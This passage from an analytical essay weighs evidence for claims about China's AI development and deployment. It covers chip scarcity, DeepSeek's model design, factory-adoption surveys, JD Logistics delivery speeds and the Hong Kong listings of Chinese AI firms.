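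The manufacturing wall has held up better. Chow and Chen reported in *Huawei, DeepSeek strengthen China’s AI self-reliance with collaboration on V4 model* that DeepSeek had warned it could serve only a limited volume of V4 requests until Huawei shipped its new Ascend 950PR systems in quantity, in the second half of the year. Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent had ordered hundreds of thousands of these chips before V4 came out, and the price rose by 20 percent in a few weeks, according to The Information. China is making some progress with the equipment needed to produce more, though foreign suppliers still have most of its chip equipment market. Domestic firms' share rose from 10 percent in 2021 to 21 percent in 2025, according to ETO's *Chinese AI undercuts American models* (2026).

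Reports from 2026 differ on how badly the shortage hurts. Trivium China's *China's AI leaders warn of compute crunch* (2026) covers a March panel that included the heads of Moonshot, Zhipu and other companies. By the World AI Conference in July, Alvin Wang Graylin, writing for Asia Society, thought that scarcity had become "a managed condition rather than a crisis". Chinese labs still wanted better chips but had reorganized their work around the shortage. One drawback was the time engineers spent adapting models to Chinese hardware. At the conference, Alibaba's chip subsidiary T-Head released its AI software as open source, according to Chen Yangyuan's *From Single Cards to Full Systems* (2026). That could help lower the software barrier, but if every Chinese chipmaker promotes its own software, developers will have to support several small platforms instead of one big one.

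### How scarcity shapes a model

Zhao's example of efficient design is DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024. It is a Mixture-of-Experts model, which contains many smaller networks, called experts, and a router that sends each token to only a few of them. V3 therefore uses only about 5.5 percent of its parameters for each token. It needs roughly an eighteenth of the arithmetic of an ordinary model of the same size, which uses all its parameters for every token.

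The design saves much less memory. The next token may need any expert, so all 671 billion parameters must stay loaded, usually across many chips, and data must move quickly between them. This was a problem for DeepSeek because it trained V3 on H800s, which Nvidia had adapted for China by slowing the connections between chips. Much of DeepSeek's engineering went into keeping the chips busy while data was moving. The method it later verified on both Nvidia and Huawei hardware also deals with this problem, by distributing the experts among chips.

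DeepSeek reported using 2.788 million hours of chip time to train V3. At $2 an hour, that comes to about $5.6 million, not counting salaries, earlier experiments or the cost of buying the chips. Many commentators took the low cost as proof that export controls had failed and that AI developers didn't need huge numbers of advanced American chips. Gregory Allen told Congress that the first conclusion had some merit, but he rejected the second.

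V4-Pro supports Allen's point. It has 1.6 trillion parameters, about 2.4 times as many as V3, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek V4 AI Model Backed by Huawei*, and DeepSeek charged about $3.48 per million tokens of output. DeepSeek used efficiency to build a bigger model at a price customers would accept, rather than to keep the model small. Zhao also concedes that Mixture-of-Experts isn't unique to Chinese models. Any company that pays for inference wants it to be cheaper, so the design alone is weak evidence of scarcity. The work on slow connections and Huawei chips is better evidence, because a lab with unrestricted access to Nvidia's best hardware would have had little reason to do it.

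### Talent, data and the problem of cause

Zhao doesn't cite talent or data as a cause of the divergence, although both could affect it. Allen traces some of DeepSeek's efficiency to its origins in High-Flyer, an investment firm whose staff already knew how to get the most out of computing hardware. If Allen is right, another lab with equally few chips but without such staff might have done worse. Chinese companies behave as if skilled people were scarce. At the end of 2025, ByteDance increased its bonus pool by 35 percent and its budget for pay rises by 150 percent, according to the South China Morning Post.

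ETO lists a draft Chinese government policy from 2026 to increase the quantity and quality of training datasets for various industries, which suggests that officials see a shortage of data too. In Grace Shao's unverified account, Chinese labs buy expert-labelled data after American labs have paid several times as much for a period of exclusive use. If she is right, the American labs' higher spending on data would explain part of the capability lag, even if both countries had the same chips.

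Recent figures also cast doubt on capital as an explanation for the capability gap. The American lead in private investment grew from 12 to 1 in 2024 to 23 to 1 in 2025, yet by late 2026 China's lag on broad indexes was shorter than the seven months Zhao cites. If private investment largely determined capability, the lag should have grown rather than shrunk. It may still grow, because data centres take years to build. A lag measured in months can also shrink while the difference in ability does not.

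A shortage of investment also does little to explain why Chinese companies give their products away. ByteDance and Alibaba have plenty of money and still offer free chatbots, so competition and customers' habits must matter more.

Stronger evidence of cause would come from a company whose circumstances changed while most other things stayed the same. The closest case is DeepSeek, which trained V3 on Nvidia chips, moved its training software to Huawei chips, and released V4 late. But 36Kr also reported a serious training failure in mid-2025 and changes in how DeepSeek made decisions, so chips were not the only thing that changed.

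## Whether China leads in deployment: surveys and company results

Zhao's main evidence that China leads in deployment is that 67 percent of Chinese industrial firms have AI in production, compared with 34 percent of similar American firms. The essay doesn't name the survey, so it is unclear who answered, what counted as deployment or who paid for the research. The German consultancy MHP (2025) also reported a figure of 67 percent for Chinese industrial companies, but it measured the use of digital twins, or virtual copies of equipment and processes, in production facilities. A digital twin need not involve AI, and MHP's American figure was 49 percent. Until someone identifies the survey Zhao used, the claim that Chinese factories use AI at double the American rate deserves little weight.

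### AI in factories

*Industry 4.0 Barometer 2026* (2026), a later MHP survey, asked 200 people in each country nearly the same question, about whether their company used AI in manufacturing-related processes, such as predictive maintenance or autonomous robots. In China, 71 percent reported partial or full deployment, compared with 57 percent in the US. China's rate was about a quarter higher, not double. With samples this small, chance alone could put the true gap anywhere from about 5 to 23 percentage points. "Partial" could also mean a single production line, and the respondents in all countries included people from retail, healthcare and advertising.

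*Industry 4.0 lags in home of Industrie 4.0* (Blackman, 2025) reports that MHP belongs to Porsche and runs the survey with LMU Munich. MHP sells advice on digitalization, so it gains when German manufacturers worry about falling behind. It therefore has a reason to make foreign companies look advanced, but no obvious reason to favour China over the US.

A two-to-one Chinese lead like Zhao's may owe a lot to how the survey question was worded. *Industry 4.0 Barometer 2024* (Herf, Hager and Schreiber, 2024) reported answers to a yes-or-no question about AI in production, and 94 percent of respondents in China said yes, compared with 46 percent in the US. By the 2026 edition, the Chinese figure had fallen by 23 points and the American one had risen by 11. Chinese factories are unlikely to have removed AI on that scale. A company that was only testing AI could answer yes in the earlier survey,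 while the later one offered separate answers for tests and plans. The two surveys also had different respondents, which could account for some of the change.

Figures from inside China are lower than Zhao's. China Innovation Watch cites the research firm IDC, which found that 47.5 percent of Chinese industrial firms used AI and agents in 2025, up from 9.6 percent in 2024. The rise is so steep that a change in definition or sample may explain part of it. The newsletter also reports that 33 percent of industrial deployment is in research and design, 32 percent in management and operations, and 24 percent in production. Sinolytics, a consultancy, uses data from a Chinese research institute that put AI's share in manufacturing at 25.9 percent in 2025, still behind research and marketing. Much of the AI in Chinese industrial firms may therefore be in offices and design departments.

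American figures vary just as widely, mostly with company size. McElheran and colleagues used a mandatory Census Bureau survey of about 28,500 manufacturing plants, in which 22.8 percent reported any use of AI as of 2021. That is the most reliable sample, but it is old and covers one country. In 2024, Deloitte surveyed 600 executives at manufacturers with at least $500 million in revenue. According to Reliamag, 29 percent were using AI across a facility or a network of facilities, and another 23 percent were running pilots. *AI Progress Report, Manufacturing* describes a Microsoft-sponsored survey of 300 manufacturers in which 35 percent had AI in production. The share was 77 percent among the largest companies and 4 percent among the smallest. The gap between two national surveys could therefore vary widely depending on the mix of large and small firms in each.

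### The rest of the economy

Zhao suggests more broadly that China may be ahead in deployment across the whole economy. JPMorganChase also describes the United States as betting on the frontier and China as betting on deployment, but that does not show that China leads in deployment. Richard Gray and Michael Gary of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, reviewed three broader surveys in *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race* and found it unclear whether China has any advantage.

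| Survey | What it counted | China | US |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAS, July 2024 | Organizations using generative AI | 83% | 65% |
| McKinsey, March 2025 | Respondents using AI for work | 56% (Greater China) | 57% (North America) |
| Microsoft, November 2025 | Working-age people using AI | 15.4% | 26.3% |
| Herf and colleagues, 2024 | AI in production processes, yes or no | 94% | 46% |
| MHP, 2026 | AI partly or fully deployed in manufacturing | 71% | 57% |

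China's best result in the think tank's review comes from a survey by SAS, an American company that sells AI software. The survey covered 1,600 decision-makers worldwide and found that China led in using generative AI, according to the South China Morning Post's *China leads world in generative AI adoption, underscoring country’s progress*. But American organizations led in fully implementing the technology, according to Quartz's *China is leading the world in using AI, study says*, and full implementation is closer to what Zhao means by deployment.

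McKinsey's near-tie is also less informative than it looks. In Greater China, 25 percent of respondents used AI regularly for work and 31 percent used it both for work and personally, for a total of 56 percent. In North America, the figures were 15 and 42 percent, for a total of 57 percent. CSIS treats these totals as shares of organizations, but they seem to count people who use AI themselves. A manager who drafts emails with a chatbot would count even if the company had not deployed AI.

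Microsoft's estimate covers the most people, and it shows that a clearly larger share of people use AI in the US than in China. China still has far more users, about 150 million compared with 58 million, because its population is larger. The total matters to a company selling apps or collecting data, but the share is a better measure of how far AI has spread through an economy.

China's most solid lead is in factory robots. It had 2,027,200 in operation in 2024, compared with 393,700 in the US, according to CSIS. China has about four times as many people, so its lead per person is only about 25 percent. Many factory robots repeat a fixed program and use no AI. The count shows that Chinese manufacturers are willing to automate and have machines that AI could later control, but it doesn't measure how many have deployed AI.

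Even a large Chinese lead in factories would not show that China leads across the whole economy, because manufacturing makes up only about a quarter of Chinese output and about a tenth of American output. The evidence fits a narrower claim, that China is probably ahead in deploying AI in manufacturing, by an uncertain margin, and the US is ahead in the share of people who use AI.

### Zhao's three reasons

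Zhao credits China's faster deployment to adapted open models, lighter compliance, and complete solutions that encourage deep integration.

The first reason has some support. According to notes to an August 2025 episode of Zhao's podcast, more than 60 companies owned by the central government and more than 40 owned by local governments had deployed DeepSeek's model. But the notes also describe Beijing's push for domestic AI infrastructure, so politics may have mattered as much as pragmatism. American companies use open models too. CSIS points out that Airbnb uses Alibaba's Qwen for customer service.

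The evidence on compliance is mixed. In MHP's 2026 survey, 76 percent of Chinese respondents said their company had uniform rules for access to its data, compared with 92 percent of Americans. That fits Zhao's account of lighter procedures in China. But Herf and colleagues found that Chinese companies saw getting and sharing data, internally and with other companies, as a significant obstacle, and suspected that China's restrictive data rules were partly to blame. So a factory might buy an AI system quickly and then wait months for the data it needs.

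If complete solutions led to deep integration, Chinese companies should have less trouble getting beyond pilots. Zhao cites Deloitte's remark that many American manufacturers are stuck in "pilot purgatory", but the problem is not only American. In a Deloitte survey of more than 590 leaders in energy, resources and industrial companies worldwide, only 26 percent said their organization had moved at least 40 percent of its AI experiments into production. Sinolytics thinks the main bottleneck in China is now reliably delivering measurable business value. PwC's *Global AI Performance Study China Report* (2026) credits Chinese companies with high investment and strong infrastructure but says they need to get better at implementing innovations at scale.

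Chinese managers are more positive about their own projects. In the 2024 MHP survey, 86 percent said their company finished AI projects on time. But in the 2026 edition, 52 percent expected AI to have a significant or groundbreaking effect on production within five years, compared with 75 percent of Americans. Chinese companies may be using AI for modest improvements. That would fit Zhao's description of them as pragmatic, but not the claim that AI is deeply built into their operations.

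In *China's AI Implementation Gap* (2024), Jeffrey Ding rejects the idea that China has any advantage in deployment. He argues that China is weak at spreading new technology through its economy, citing its limited adoption of earlier information technologies. The essay came out before DeepSeek's success in early 2025 and the rapid adoption that followed, so it may understate what Chinese companies have done since. But cloud use, one of its concerns, remains relatively low in China, and companies without cloud systems find it harder to install and update AI.

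### Delivery times

In logistics, Zhao says JD Logistics has used AI to offer 12-hour delivery in core Chinese cities, while Amazon Prime takes one to two days. This compares JD's best service in its best locations with Amazon's ordinary one. Amazon now also offers Prime members three-hour delivery for $4.99 and one-hour delivery for $9.99, according to Yicai Global's *JD.Com, Amazon Slash Delivery Times to Hours*.

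JD's deliveries were also fast long before the current generation of AI. In 2018, it delivered 90 percent of packages within 24 hours, according to Axios' *Amazon's flex pales against Chinese counterparts* (2019), which credited this partly to JD's control of the whole process from warehouse to front door. Payload Asia (2023) later reported that over 90 percent of JD's retail orders arrived the same or the next day. The two measures differ slightly, but they show no large jump that AI could explain.

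Warehouses explain more of JD's speed. By the end of 2024, JD Logistics managed over 3,600 of them, including some run by other companies, with more than 32 million square metres of space, according to the Universal Postal Union's *JD Logistics*. Goods stored near the customer don't have far to travel. Couriers also make more deliveries per kilometre in dense cities, and lower wages make frequent trips affordable. JD is expanding the same way in Europe, with more than 60 warehouse and distribution sites. AI can help by predicting which goods each warehouse will need, but measuring its effect would require comparing similar warehouses with and without it.

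In Zhao's other logistics example, AI-powered consolidation at Cainiao, Alibaba's logistics company, cut cross-border delivery times by 50 percent. This is a better kind of evidence because it compares a company with itself. But consolidation means combining parcels into shared shipments, which can save time even without AI. Zhao also doesn't give the original delivery times or the routes.

### The three listings

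Zhao reports that Biren raised $717 million in its Hong Kong listing, MiniMax $619 million and Zhipu $558 million. The total, about $1.9 billion, is less than 5 percent of OpenAI's $40 billion round in 2025. The listings show that investors would buy shares in these companies, but not whether customers renew contracts or factories use the products.

Zhao's podcast suggests a less flattering explanation for such listings. The notes to a July 2025 episode describe an "epidemic" of forced listings, in which companies go public because their investors need to sell, and include the question of why AI chip startups were rushing to the stock market despite massive losses. The episode came out before the three listings and doesn't show that investors forced any of them. It does offer a useful test for Biren, which is whether its revenue comes from commercial customers or state-directed orders. Only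 commercial orders would show that Biren's chips can win customers without government help.

MiniMax had served more than 212 million users in over 200 countries, and overseas markets brought in more than 70 percent of its revenue. The wording suggests that the user figure includes everyone who had ever used its apps, so the number of active users could be much smaller. The overseas share also doesn't show how much revenue MiniMax earned. These results are good evidence that a Chinese startup can find customers abroad, but poor evidence of deployment in China, because use of a companion app abroad doesn't add to AI use in Chinese factories or offices.

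Zhao mentions the video editor CapCut as another product that did well abroad first. But CapCut belongs to ByteDance, which could support it with far more money and traffic than a startup has.

Another set of podcast notes, from August 2025, warns against judging AI companies by their number of users. ByteDance's chatbot Doubao had 100 million users and Tencent's Yuanbao had 24.8 million, but the notes present Tencent as more likely to win because it was adding AI to WeChat, advertising and games that already made money. Tencent's advertising revenue grew 20 percent, and the company kept an operating margin of 38 percent while doubling its investment in AI. Neither figure isolates the effect of AI. The margin covers the whole company, including games, and advertising revenue can grow because Tencent sells more space or because advertisers spend more. The warning about user numbers also applies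 to MiniMax's 212 million users.

### Zhao's four signals

Zhao's four signals, meant for the 6 to 12 months after the essay, were inference prices, revenue mix, renewals and overseas consumer sales.

Zhao expected prices to fall steadily, but Chinese developers reportedly raised some of them in spring 2026. Models may still have become more efficient, since a developer short of chips can charge more even when each answer takes less computing. Chips were short that spring, as DeepSeek's limited V4 service showed. The earlier price cuts aren't clear evidence of efficiency either, because they came largely from competition among developers. Zhao is mainly interested in the cost of a useful task, which depends on how many tokens the model needs as well as the price per token. If a new model costs 30 percent more per token but needs half as many, the task becomes 35 percent cheaper.

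The best evidence on revenue covers the industry as a whole. According to Asia Society, Chinese labs were growing mainly by selling inference abroad by July 2026, whereas Zhao said to watch consumer products. The amounts may still be small. Stanford HAI estimates Zhipu's annualized revenue at $53 million, less than a tenth of what the company raised in its listing.

There appear to be no public data on renewals, which would be the best test of whether customers keep using AI after the first contract. Companies seldom have to publish renewal rates and can define them in flattering ways. Zhao's timetable was also too short to capture renewals, since a one-year contract signed after the essay appeared would not come up for renewal before mid-February 2027.
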